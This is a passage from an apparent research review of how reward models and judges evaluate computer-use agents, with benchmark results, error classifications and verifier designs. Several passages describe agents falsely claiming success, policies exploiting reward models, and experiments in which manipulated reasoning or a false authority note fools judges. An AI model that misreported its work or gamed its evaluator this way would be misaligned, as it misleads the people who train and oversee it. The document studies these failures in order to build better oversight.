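| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 18% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 17% |

GPT-4o mini judged about 80% of runs correctly without seeing the page and 83% with a screenshot. Rejecting every run would have been correct 73% of the time. Seeing the page mainly helped it recognise successes, and it accepted about as many failures either way. This is better evidence for the conclusion about the screen than the OSReward ablations, but GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and stronger judges may use screenshots better.

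If the agent's reasoning makes judges lenient, removing it should make them reject more failures. The published averages don't show whether this happens, because they combine verdict flips in both directions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested the link more directly and found that rewriting the agent's reasoning, while leaving the screenshots and actions unchanged, produced many false positives.

False text can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots contradict it. That experiment used deliberately altered text, so it doesn't show how many ordinary errors false text causes. In OSReward, removing the reasoning corrected 4.9% of verdicts on average, though some of those corrections could be chance. The reasoning probably causes a minority of the judges' mistakes, but on balance it helps them slightly.

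### Failures that only the screen reveals

Annotators tagged each failed run in OSReward with one or more causes. Reasoning and planning errors, such as following a wrong plan or stopping too early, were by far the most common and appeared in 86% of the failed runs. The other causes were action errors (the agent had the right plan but clicked or typed incorrectly), perception errors (it misread the screen) and memory errors (it forgot or contradicted something from earlier in the run).

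On OSReward-Hard, perception errors were the hardest for judges to catch, followed by action errors. Judges were much better at catching reasoning and planning errors. In one perception error, the agent found the right Yahoo Finance page of statistics about Nvidia's shares but misread the figure it was supposed to report. To catch this, a judge has to read the same small text correctly.

This pattern fits the idea that judges depend on text. A bad plan usually shows in the agent's written reasoning, but an agent that misreads the screen will confidently repeat the wrong figure in its reasoning. However, the pattern would look much the same if judges were simply bad at reading screenshots.

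*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) provides direct evidence of such reading problems. It describes a system in which a vision-language model summarises each run, and a judge uses the summaries to choose the best of several runs. In one photo-editing task, the model missed a minus sign in a screenshot and wrote that the agent had changed the colour vibrancy to 17, when the agent had changed it to −17, so the judge received a false account of the run. In another example, a reasonable-sounding summary led the judge to choose the wrong run.

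Judges sometimes make mistakes because the screen doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that span several Windows applications, compared Qwen3-VL-Plus as a judge with two human annotators on 518 intermediate goals from 100 tasks. The judge agreed closely with the annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.87), and most disagreements came from ambiguous images rather than faulty logic. The judge wrongly accepted a step when the history suggested success but another window covered the result. It wrongly rejected one when the agent had reached the goal briefly and then minimised the window.

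The two explanations are hard to separate when a window is covered. The judge followed the text because the screenshot did not show enough to decide, so the mistake comes from both missing evidence and misplaced trust.

Missing evidence may also explain why long runs are difficult to judge. On OSWorld, Sun and colleagues found that judges accepted 20% of failed runs of up to 16 steps, but 37% of longer ones. They attribute the increase to judges seeing at most five screenshots. Yet showing judges as many as sixteen screenshots didn't improve accuracy on OSReward. Either the decisive evidence often appears even earlier in the run, or the judges make poor use of the extra images.

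### Two classifications of judging errors

AgentRewardBench and CUARewardBench examine individual mistakes and group them by cause. AgentRewardBench describes four kinds of error that a GPT-4o judge made on web tasks.

One kind of mistake is a grounding mismatch, in which the agent misunderstands the page and the judge repeats its mistake. In one example, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column, but the agent opened the second product in the first row. The agent wrote that this was the right product, and the judge, which had no screenshot, agreed. Another kind is misleading agent reasoning. In one case, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then stated that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim in its explanation.

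A judge can also miss a detail of the instruction. The cereal run from the beginning is an example, and the judge even wrote in its explanation that the agent had purchased the box. Finally, judges sometimes misunderstand an action. In one run, an agent had to report the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. It found the time but reported that the task was impossible. The judge noticed the time on the screen and accepted the run.

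In all four examples, the judge accepted a failure. Lù and colleagues don't count how often each kind of mistake occurred, or give an example from the 50 successes that GPT-4o wrongly rejected. They note that judges easily agree with an agent's mistaken reasoning, and compare this with earlier research on how language models tend to agree with users.

*CUARewardBench* does give counts, for 53 errors that GLM-4.5V-106B made with the stricter prompt.

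| Kind of error | Errors | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | 35.8% | The model recognised that the agent had correctly set a comma as the decimal separator, but then reasoned its way to the opposite verdict |
| Visual understanding | 16 | 30.2% | The agent left the last few characters of a line without strike-through, and the model accepted the run |
| Action understanding | 9 | 17.0% | The agent clicked "OK" in a dialog box, but the model concluded that it hadn't confirmed the change |
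| Missing software knowledge | 8 | 15.1% | The agent magnified the whole screen instead of enlarging the text, and the model didn't know that Ubuntu has separate settings for these |
| State not visible | 1 | 1.9% | No screenshot showed the size of the picture that the agent had compressed in GIMP |

These shares come from a fairly strict reward model. With this prompt, GLM-4.5V wrongly rejected 32 runs and wrongly accepted 22, so most of the 53 classified errors must be wrong rejections. A more lenient judge could make a different mix of errors. Reasoning and visual errors also differ by only three cases, too few to establish which is more common.

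The model also had to infer the agent's actions from consecutive screenshots, which probably caused many of the nine action errors. A judge that receives the actions as text should make fewer such errors, but it may make the kind that Lù and colleagues attribute to misleading text. This may be why only one of the two classifications has a category for misleading reasoning.

### When the judge has the right evidence

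Some judges can use tools to inspect the environment instead of relying on a recording. This gives them better evidence, but they can still make mistakes. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, lists four ways they fail: they don't use a tool they need, use the wrong tool, misinterpret a tool's output, or reason incorrectly from accurate evidence.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether a misleading remark can override a judge's own findings. They gave judges with tools a false note that was attributed to an authority and presented as coming from an earlier screening. The note had no bearing on the right answer, but in the worst case across four judges and five datasets, it overturned 40% of the verdicts that a judge had otherwise got right.

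Some of the judges in this experiment checked the result, reached the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the note. Others invented evidence to support the note, or stopped investigating at the first sign that it might be right. An agent's claim of success has less authority than an official note, so its effect may be smaller. Still, the results make it more plausible that a judge can see a failure on the screen and accept the run anyway.

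When Rosset and colleagues replaced the models in two older verifiers with GPT-5.2, a stronger model, agreement with human labels improved only modestly. This suggests that many errors come from how a verifier collects and weighs evidence.

### Side effects and repetition

The judge that Lù and colleagues designed for AgentRewardBench also answered the experts' questions about side effects and loops. It was very poor at detecting side effects, whichever model it used.

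Since the experts flagged only 6.5% of the test runs for side effects, a judge that flagged runs at random would have a precision of about 6.5%. GPT-4o mini, using the accessibility tree, had a precision of 7.2%. It caught 51 of the 72 cases, but only by flagging about 700 runs, nearly two thirds of the set.

| Judge and view of the final page | Precision on side effects | Share of side effects caught | Precision on repetition | Share of repetition caught |
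|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 14.1% | 44.4% | 82.0% | 94.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tree | 14.0% | 34.7% | 82.8% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o, tree | 7.7% | 91.7% | 80.4% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.3, tree | 6.9% | 79.2% | 80.1% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, tree | 9.0% | 55.6% | 88.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, tree | 7.2% | 70.8% | 78.6% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, screenshot | 6.6% | 31.9% | 92.3% | 18.5% |

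Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of these judges, was wrong about six of every seven runs it flagged for side effects. The judges may have flagged any unnecessary step, because the question asks about actions that "could lead to" side effects. Lù and colleagues measured agreement between experts only for success, so it is also unclear how reliably people can answer this question. The low precision may partly reflect a vague question and inconsistent labels, but a developer who penalised an agent for flagged runs would still mostly be penalising harmless ones.

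Judges were far better at detecting repetition, partly because it was common. The published recalls imply that the experts flagged it in 584 runs, so random flagging would have a precision of about 53%. GPT-4o's precision was much higher, and it missed only 18 of the 584 cases.

Repetition is also easier to detect from text, since a judge only has to find the same actions recurring in the list. GPT-4o mini detected 59% of cases with no view of the page, 46% with the accessibility tree and 18% with the screenshot. The page information seems to have made it rely less on the list of actions.

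### Failures the benchmarks hardly test

Most runs in these benchmarks come from agents that were trying to do the task and had no incentive to convince the judge under test. In reinforcement learning, the policy's rewards come from the reward model, so a misleading pattern that is rare in a benchmark can become common if it earns a high reward. A low error rate on ordinary runs therefore doesn't show how accurate a reward model would remain during training.

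A small benchmark can miss rare failures. *CUARewardBench* acknowledges that its 272 runs, 133 of which failed, may not cover them. If a certain kind of failure made up 1% of all failures, a random sample of 133 failed runs would have about a one in four chance of containing none.

OSReward can't test whether a judge would notice lasting harm. Only one successful run had a lasting unwanted effect, and Sun and colleagues removed it from the set used for rating side effects.

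Failures that leave no trace in the recording are even harder to measure, because OSReward's annotators could have missed them too. The benchmark would then count the judge's mistake as a correct verdict. In CUARewardBench, only one of the 53 errors came from a state that the screenshots didn't show, but that doesn't mean such failures are rare in practice.

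## Can reward models judge steps and quality?

Reward models are much less reliable at judging single steps or the quality of a successful run than at judging whether a run succeeded. In CUARewardBench, the best single model was about 68% accurate on key steps chosen for their difficulty. In OSReward, the best judge scored 63.5% at rating the quality of successful runs, where giving every run the same rating would score 50%.

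### One verdict for many steps

For the cereal run, an outcome reward model returns a single 0, even though most of the steps were right. In GRPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, the policy attempts each task several times, and training favours the runs with above-average rewards. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, give the advantage of step k in run i, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that step, as

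Âᵢ,ₖ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for run i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all runs in the group. The right-hand side doesn't contain k, so every step in a run gets the same advantage. If the cereal run gets a below-average reward, training discourages the search for the product as much as the early stop. Averaging over many runs partly corrects this, because good steps occur more often in successful runs, but a verdict on each step could identify the mistake directly.

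A final verdict also comes too late to prevent a mistake. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can't book a plane ticket eight times and keep the best attempt, because it may not be able to get a refund for the others. In such cases, a reward model has to judge an action before the agent carries it out.

### What makes a step correct

*CUARewardBench* counts a step as correct if it makes eventual success more likely, or in symbols:

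p(success | oᵢ₊₁, aᵢ) > p(success | oᵢ)

A step is incorrect if it lowers this probability and redundant if it leaves it unchanged. The benchmark includes correct steps from failed runs and incorrect steps from successful runs. It mostly leaves out redundant steps because they do little harm and annotators found them hard to identify reliably.

The annotators had to estimate these probabilities, but the definition doesn't specify which agent continues the run. The probabilities depend on the agent, since a capable one would probably undo a wrong click that a weak one might never notice.

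Annotators labelled only 346 steps in the 272 runs, 182 as "key good" actions and 164 as "key bad" ones. A key good action helps a lot but is not an obvious choice. An example might be opening Ubuntu's separate text-size setting when the user asks for larger text. A key bad action does a lot of damage but looks reasonable, such as ending the run once the cereal is in the cart.

Formally, a key bad action greatly lowers the probability of success and is also one that the agent is very likely to take. These two conditions conflict if both probabilities describe the same agent. If the agent takes the action with probability p, then

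change in p(success) = (1 − p) × [p(success | this action) − p(success | any other action)]

An action the agent takes 90% of the time can therefore lower its chance of success by at most 10 percentage points, because the earlier estimate already accounted for the likely mistake. The definition works better if a competent user would continue the run and p describes a typical agent.

This selection makes the test harder than judging ordinary steps. A model that accepted plausible actions would do well on most steps of most runs, but here it would tend to accept the bad actions and reject the good ones, so it could score below 50%.

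### Results on key steps

GLM-4.5V-106B was the most accurate single model at judging steps, with 67.9% accuracy. Labeling every step correct would have scored 52.6%. The same model was 82.0% accurate at judging whole runs, where labeling every run a success would have scored 51.1%.

The 14-point gap doesn't show that steps are generally harder to judge than runs, because the team chose deceptive steps but only limited the runs to tasks of moderate difficulty. The models are open-weight ones from 2025, so current models may do better on both.

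*CUARewardBench* used two prompts to test how well models judge steps. One gives the model the trajectory only up to the current step, and the other gives it the full trajectory. The table shows six general and computer-use models.

| Model | Accuracy, run so far | Accuracy, full run | Bad steps caught, run so far | Bad steps caught, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.0% | 55.8% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
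| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.7% | 64.0% | 41.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.1% | 60.7% | 34.8% | 33.5% |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 67.9% | 66.9% | 44.5% | 67.7% |
| GUI-OWL-7B | 63.3% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 26.2% |
| GUI-OWL-32B | 61.6% | 59.5% | 50.6% | 26.8% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that a model is more lenient when it sees only the run so far, since a deceptive action may look fine until its consequences appear. GLM-4.5V's results fit this explanation. When it saw the full run, it caught many more bad steps but accepted only 66% of the good ones, down from 89%, so its accuracy hardly changed.

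However, only GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-32B became stricter with the full run. The other four caught fewer bad steps, and both GUI-OWL models caught only about half as many. Average accuracy was about 61% with either prompt. The two prompts also differ in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing later steps. A cleaner test would keep the wording the same and only add or remove the rest of the run.

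### A label for every step

CUAStepBench, which Wan and colleagues introduced with their SeekJudge reward model, has a human label on every executed step. Its 278 runs, one per task, cover 177 applications on Android, Windows, Ubuntu, macOS and the web. They contain 5,634 steps, or about 20 per run.

A step counts as an error only if it harms the final result or if a later step uses its wrong result. A detour counts as correct, and so does ignoring a warning if the agent later recovers. In the cereal run, only the final claim of completion would be an error. Under this rule, the blame falls on the step where the run went wrong, even if the agent then follows the wrong plan for another ten steps.

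Only about 500 of the steps are errors. A judge that called every step correct would therefore be about 91% accurate without finding a single mistake. For this reason, SeekJudge's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* treats error steps as the positive class and scores judges by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of flagged steps that are errors, and recall is the share of errors the judge flags. The leaderboard pools the steps from all runs, so longer runs count for more.

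The table shows the published step results and, for comparison, those of a program that flags every step. CUAJudge, another team's judge, reads many screenshots at once.

| Judge | Underlying model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0% |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9% |
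| SeekJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4% | 20.4% | 27.3% |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 21.2% |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5% |
| Program that flags every step | | about 9% | 100% | about 16% |

The best judge finds about 215 of the 500 errors and wrongly flags about 226 correct steps. Counting the errors it misses, it makes about 511 mistakes, slightly more than the 500 a judge would make by never flagging anything. But a step it flags is more than five times as likely to be an error as a step picked at random. OS-Themis does no better than the program that flags everything.

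The same judge has an F1 of 74.9% on whole runs, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Success is the positive class for runs, and about half of the runs succeeded, so a judge that accepted every run would have an F1 of about 69%.

The step scores may understate what judges can do. CUAJudge and OS-Themis don't normally judge steps, so Wan and colleagues gave them SeekJudge's step prompt. It has judges sort steps into nine classes, three of which the benchmark counts as errors. One of these three is pointless repetition whose result no later step needs, but human annotators would usually label such a step correct. A judge can therefore lose precision by following the prompt.

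The runs are also unusually hard to judge. The team ran SeekJudge on a pool of candidates and kept those for which it had little confidence in either success or failure. An independent expert who judged the 278 runs agreed with the final verdicts on only 80.9% of them. The step labels have no such figure, so it is unclear how well a person would do on them.

The best model judge on whole runs, OpenAI's Codex program with GPT-5.5, has no step score either. All the leaderboard's results come from the SeekJudge paper's logs, so other teams don't seem to have submitted any yet.

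### Choosing the next action

WebRewardBench, which Kim and colleagues published in May 2025, gives a reward model five possible next actions at each step. The model should rank the preferred action above the other four. The benchmark contains 707 such choices from Mind2Web, a dataset of human demonstrations on websites, and 69 from WebArena, for which the team made its own demonstrations.

The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank. A model gets 1 for ranking the preferred action first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and its score is the average of these values. Random ranking would give (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or about 46%. A stricter measure is the share of trajectories in which the model ranks the preferred action first at every step.

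The next table shows the WebArena results for models that received the page as text. Some also received a reference checklist of the task's subgoals.

| Model | Checklist | Mean reciprocal rank | Trajectories with every step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 34.4% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 60.0% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | No | 59.2% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 69.7% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Yes | 52.3% | 5% |
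| Web-Shepherd-8B | Yes | 97.8% | 85% |

Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini did worse than random ranking. Adding a screenshot to the text and checklist lowered GPT-4o's score from 69.7% to 59.7%.

Kim and colleagues report that Web-Shepherd, their trained process reward model, got every step right in 85% of WebArena trajectories, compared with 5% for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini had no checklist in that comparison, and it reached 15% with one. The WebArena percentages are also consistent with a set of only 20 trajectories, in which case 85% would be 17 trajectories. On the larger Mind2Web sets, Web-Shepherd got every step right in 51% to 61% of trajectories, compared with 5% to 12% for GPT-4o with the same inputs.

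Getting every step right becomes harder as runs get longer. The trajectories here average about 3.5 choices, so a model that is right on 95% of choices would get through about 84% of trajectories without a mistake. If each trajectory had 20 choices, it would get through about 36%.

Web-Shepherd also had an advantage from its training data, which contains about 40,000 comparisons between better and worse actions, with human demonstrations on websites from Mind2Web's pool. Training on those websites can't explain its whole lead, since it did even better on WebArena, which has its own self-hosted sites.

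More than one action can also be right. For example, an agent might click on a search box first or type into it directly. Kim and colleagues used rules to remove some of these cases from their training data, but a model can lose points in any ranking test of this kind by preferring an equally good action.

### What the three formats measure

| Format | Benchmark | Labelled material | What a high score means | What the score leaves open |
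|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label key steps | CUARewardBench | 346 selected steps | The model can tell whether a deceptive or non-obvious action helped | Whether it can find errors among ordinary steps |
| Label all steps | CUAStepBench | 5,634 steps | The model can find the few errors in a complete run | Whether it could have prevented them |
| Rank candidate actions | WebRewardBench | 776 choices between five actions | The model can pick a good next action | Whether it would notice that every option is bad |

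A good score in one format doesn't guarantee a good score in another. Given the full run, GLM-4.5V wrongly rejected 34% of the key good actions and caught 68% of the key bad ones. At the same rates on CUAStepBench, where about 9% of steps are errors, only about 16% of the steps it flagged would be real errors. It would probably do better, because ordinary correct steps are easier to recognise, but the key-step test doesn't measure how much better.

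Ranking has the opposite weakness, because it only tests relative scores. A model could rank all the preferred actions first and still give every action a low score. The situations also come from human demonstrations that followed a sensible route, so they don't test whether the model can help an agent that is already on the wrong page, when good advice might matter most.

WebRewardBench is the closest test of how well a reward model chooses between actions during a run. CUAStepBench is more relevant to finding the mistake in a finished run, because a judge has to search the whole run without knowing which steps are important.

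OS-Critic Bench, which Wan and colleagues include in their comparison, is also a step-level benchmark. It labels 738 candidate actions that no agent carried out and has no verdicts on whole runs. AgentRx (2026), which Rosset and colleagues describe, is a narrower step-level benchmark. It identifies the critical step at which a run failed and assigns the failure to one of nine kinds of cause.

### When a login wall blocks the agent

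CUAVerifierBench measures the agent's execution without labelling individual steps, through a process label for each run that is separate from the outcome label. The Universal Verifier calculates its process score from a list of criteria for the task:

process score = points earned / points available

Only criteria that apply to the situation count. For example, if the instruction allows non-organic blueberries when organic ones are unavailable, the criterion for non-organic blueberries applies only when the shop has no organic ones.

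Suppose the cereal task has 4 points for finding the right box, 2 for adding it to the cart and 4 for placing the order. An agent that adds the cereal to the cart and then stops for no good reason earns 6 out of 10. An agent that is blocked at checkout by a login wall, and has no password, earns all 10 because the obstacle was outside its control. Both runs fail on outcome because neither placed the order. In the Browserbase part of the benchmark, a process score of at least 0.8 counts as a success, so only the blocked run would pass on process.

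The same principle applies to products that are out of stock and tests that block automated visitors. It doesn't excuse an agent that gives up after one failed attempt or invents a result.

Rosset and colleagues applied the Universal Verifier to about 600 WebTailBench runs by a GPT-5 agent. The verifier passed 63.5% of the runs on process but only 39.9% on outcome, so at least 23% were well executed but unsuccessful, according to the verifier. These runs have no human labels, so the true share could differ.

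An outcome label alone doesn't distinguish a blocked run from a careless one. Under OSReward's prompt, for example, judges must fail a run that a login wall persistently blocks, even if the agent behaved sensibly.

Human annotators agree less about process than about outcome. On the Browserbase runs, their Cohen's kappa was 0.36 to 0.45 for process and 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome. This is probably because whether an agent tried hard enough is more a matter of opinion than whether an order went through.

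The Universal Verifier's kappa with the human process labels was 0.59 on the in-house runs, which the team used to develop it, and 0.43 on the Browserbase runs. WebVoyager's verifier, which gives only one yes-or-no verdict, reached 0.40 on the Browserbase runs using GPT-5.2. With 106 runs, the difference between 0.43 and 0.40 is too small to show that a separate process score matches people's judgments better. The Universal Verifier had a much clearer advantage on outcome on the same runs, at 0.58 compared with 0.36.

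### Grading successful runs

Two successful runs can differ a lot in quality. One agent might order the cereal in eight steps, while another opens every menu first, adds an unwanted item to the cart, and then removes it. OSReward-Multi grades the 440 successful runs in OSReward for efficiency and for alignment, which here means how closely the agent's actions followed the instruction.

A run gets an efficiency rating of 1 if it is close to what an expert would do, 0.5 if it contains noticeable detours, and 0 if it is mostly repetition and failed attempts. It gets an alignment rating of 1 if everything the agent did served the task, and 0.5 if the agent did something minor outside the task whose effects were negligible or gone by the end. Excluding the one run that had a lasting unwanted effect, 380 runs are rated 1 for alignment and 59 are rated 0.5.

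Because some ratings are much more common than others, the benchmark uses macro-recall. This is the share of runs with each rating that the judge rated correctly, averaged across the ratings. The benchmark combines the two lower efficiency ratings, so both scales have two levels, and a judge that gave every run the same rating would score 50%.

| Judge | Average | Efficiency | Alignment | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
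| GPT-5.5 | 63.5% | 68.2% | 58.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.8% | 68.7% | 52.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5% | 71.4% | 47.6% | 60.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 62.6% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 56.8% | 65.8% | 47.7% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0% | 61.5% | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 49.0% | 54.0% | 44.1% | 58.5% |

Judges are noticeably better at rating efficiency than alignment. Sun and colleagues find that judges give almost every run the top alignment rating, and suggest that wasted steps are easier to spot in the record than actions that don't serve the instruction. In AgentRewardBench, judges similarly detected repetition far better than side effects.

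A score can fall below 50% because a judge rates only the runs it accepts, so it loses credit for both ratings when it wrongly rejects a successful run. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepts 95.7% of the successful runs and would score about 48% on alignment if it gave every one it accepted the top rating. Its actual score is 47.6%, so it seems to have recognised almost none of the 59 flawed runs.

The last column, AUC, measures whether a judge ranks better runs above worse ones, with ties counting as half. A constant rating again scores 50%. AUC is higher than macro-recall for every judge except Gemini 3 Flash, but the best AUC is only 66.7%. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges can partly tell good runs from flawed ones but set the boundaries between ratings in the wrong place. Wrongly rejected runs may also explain some of the difference between the two scores, since they lower macro-recall.

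The alignment scores are also imprecise. GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 5.8 points, which would mean it judged about seven more flawed runs correctly if both did equally well on the others. OSReward's published agreement figures cover only the success verdicts, so it isn't clear how consistently people would distinguish a minor unwanted action from a harmless detour.

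## What makes a reward model more accurate?

Splitting the judgment into smaller checks and training a model on many judged runs both make reward models more accurate, while adding more judges helps little. Part of each gain comes from the reward model becoming stricter rather than better at telling successes from failures. Balanced accuracy helps separate the two, because a model that only becomes stricter loses much of its gain on failures by misjudging more successes. None of these methods helps when the recording of a run lacks the decisive evidence, so some newer systems inspect the machine after the run.

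### How the Universal Verifier judges a run

Microsoft's Universal Verifier has a model write a list of criteria with points, such as placing the order in the cereal task, from the instruction alone, before it sees the agent's run. Rosset and colleagues chose this order because, in early versions, one model call both wrote the list and scored the run, and the model tended to pick criteria that the agent had already met.

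Next, a model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. The verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots per criterion, breaking ties in favor of later ones because they show the more recent state. It then extracts evidence from each one. For the order criterion in the cereal run, it would look for a confirmation page and find none.

The verifier scores the list twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with the screenshots. If the text and the screenshots conflict, it relies on the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim. In one run, the agent reported that a model had improved image captioning by 6.2% on a standard measure, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.

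The verifier checks for side effects in a separate pass, because a list written in advance can't cover everything an agent might do. For example, a user asked for a comparison of shipping costs, and the agent also put the product in the cart. The verifier judges whether the run succeeded only after this pass.

Much of the development work went into the scoring criteria. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. An early list of criteria also included ticket prices and links, which the user hadn't requested, so a good run earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those criteria, the same run earned 5 of 6 points and passed.

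The earlier verifier could also deduct points several times for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The revised verifier deducts points for the wrong name but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. The run still fails on outcome. Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better criteria accounted for about half of the improvement in kappa during development.

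### Comparison with WebVoyager and WebJudge

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older verifiers, WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge, on CUAVerifierBench. WebVoyager's judge receives the agent's final answer and up to 30 screenshots, but not the full list of actions. WebJudge extracts key points from the instruction, selects the most relevant screenshots, and judges the run from those key points, the screenshots and the actions. They tested both older verifiers with their original models and with GPT-5.2, which the Universal Verifier uses.

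| Verifier and model | In-house: kappa | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Browserbase: kappa | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
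| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The paper's main result is that the Universal Verifier reduces false positives to near zero, from at least 45% with WebVoyager and 22% with WebJudge, but those two figures come from older models. On the in-house runs, upgrading only the model to GPT-5.2 cuts the rates to 10% and 7%, or about six and four wrongly accepted runs, compared with about one for the Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier has a clearer advantage on these runs in recognising successes. Of roughly 81 successful runs, it wrongly rejects about 26, compared with about 36 for WebVoyager and 46 for WebJudge, both using GPT-5.2.

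The newer model made both older verifiers stricter, and WebJudge's kappa on the in-house runs fell. A stronger model therefore doesn't guarantee better verdicts if the procedure stays the same.

The Universal Verifier's advantage on the Browserbase runs depends on the metric. Its balanced accuracy is about 80%, compared with about 77% for WebVoyager with GPT-5.2, a much smaller gap than in kappa. But only about 16% of these runs succeeded, so accepting fewer failures matters a lot. About 61% of the runs that the Universal Verifier accepts are real successes, compared with about 36% for WebVoyager.

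Both comparisons somewhat favour the Universal Verifier. The team developed it on the in-house runs, and annotators gave the Browserbase labels in the table after seeing its verdicts. Measured against the annotators' original labels, the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had counted as successes, twice the rate in the table.

Rosset and colleagues provide the best evidence for the procedure itself by running the Universal Verifier with older models. With GPT-4o, its kappa on the in-house runs was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager with the same model. With o4-mini, it was 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. These gaps are larger than the verifier's random variation, since repeating its evaluation with identical prompts gave kappas between 0.64 and 0.71. However, the comparisons used the same runs as development.

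A reward model that agrees with people on one set of runs won't necessarily agree with them as often on another. In its original evaluation on 300 tasks, WebVoyager's judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. On CUAVerifierBench, with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4V, it agreed with them on 67% of the in-house runs and 48% of the Browserbase runs. The tasks, agents and labelling rules also differed, so the judge didn't necessarily get worse.

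The choice of verifier can also change an agent's measured success rate. On about 600 WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own judge gave the small agent Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. For a GPT-5 agent, the rates were 90.6% and 71.0%. Without human labels for these runs, it is unclear which rates are closer to the truth.

The Universal Verifier makes about 65 model calls in a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, compared with one for a simple judge. Most of these calls rate or analyse individual screenshots and can run in parallel, and a smaller model can do the ratings. The system also contains about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts.

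Rosset and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could write those prompts. Starting from blank prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 70% of the expert's kappa in 5% of the time. It mostly made small corrections for individual failures, whereas the expert derived general rules, such as separating minor flaws from critical ones. The agent also found improvements to the expert's finished prompts. The most useful was to include the score from the criteria in the input to the final step. If a run had earned at least 95% of the points, the verifier had to name a specific critical problem before rejecting it.

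### Checking milestones

OS-Themis, the reward system that Li and colleagues introduced together with OGRBench, applies a similar idea to phones and desktops as well as the web. It divides the work among four roles, all played by general models:

1. The selector picks the steps that matter for the outcome and writes down what each should have achieved.
2. The verifier compares the screenshots before and after each of these steps.
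3. The reviewer looks for missing or overly lenient checks and can send the run back for more.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

In one run, an agent had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note. It typed "Hello, world!" and stopped without saving. The verifier passed every selected step, and a judge given only those results accepted the run. After the reviewer's questions about the capital letter and the missing save, the judge rejected the run.

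Li and colleagues compared OS-Themis with two simpler methods, using the same eight models for each. The DigiRL method checks states in turn until one seems to satisfy the instruction. The ZeroGUI method judges from the last two screenshots. The last three columns show the results for Qwen3-VL-235B, the most accurate of the eight with OS-Themis.

| Method | Mean accuracy, eight models | Accuracy, Qwen3-VL-235B | Precision | Success recall |
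|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | 62.8% | 67.4% | 66.6% | 69.0% |
| ZeroGUI | 73.9% | 79.6% | 85.5% | 70.9% |
| OS-Themis | 81.6% | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.3% |

With Qwen3-VL-235B, OS-Themis accepts more of the successes and fewer of the failures than either alternative, so it reduces both kinds of error instead of trading one for the other. The average gain over ZeroGUI is 7.7 points, but GPT-5-mini raises this average a lot because it rejected almost everything under ZeroGUI and gained 20 points. The other seven models gained about 6 points on average, and the three smallest Qwen models only 2 to 4.

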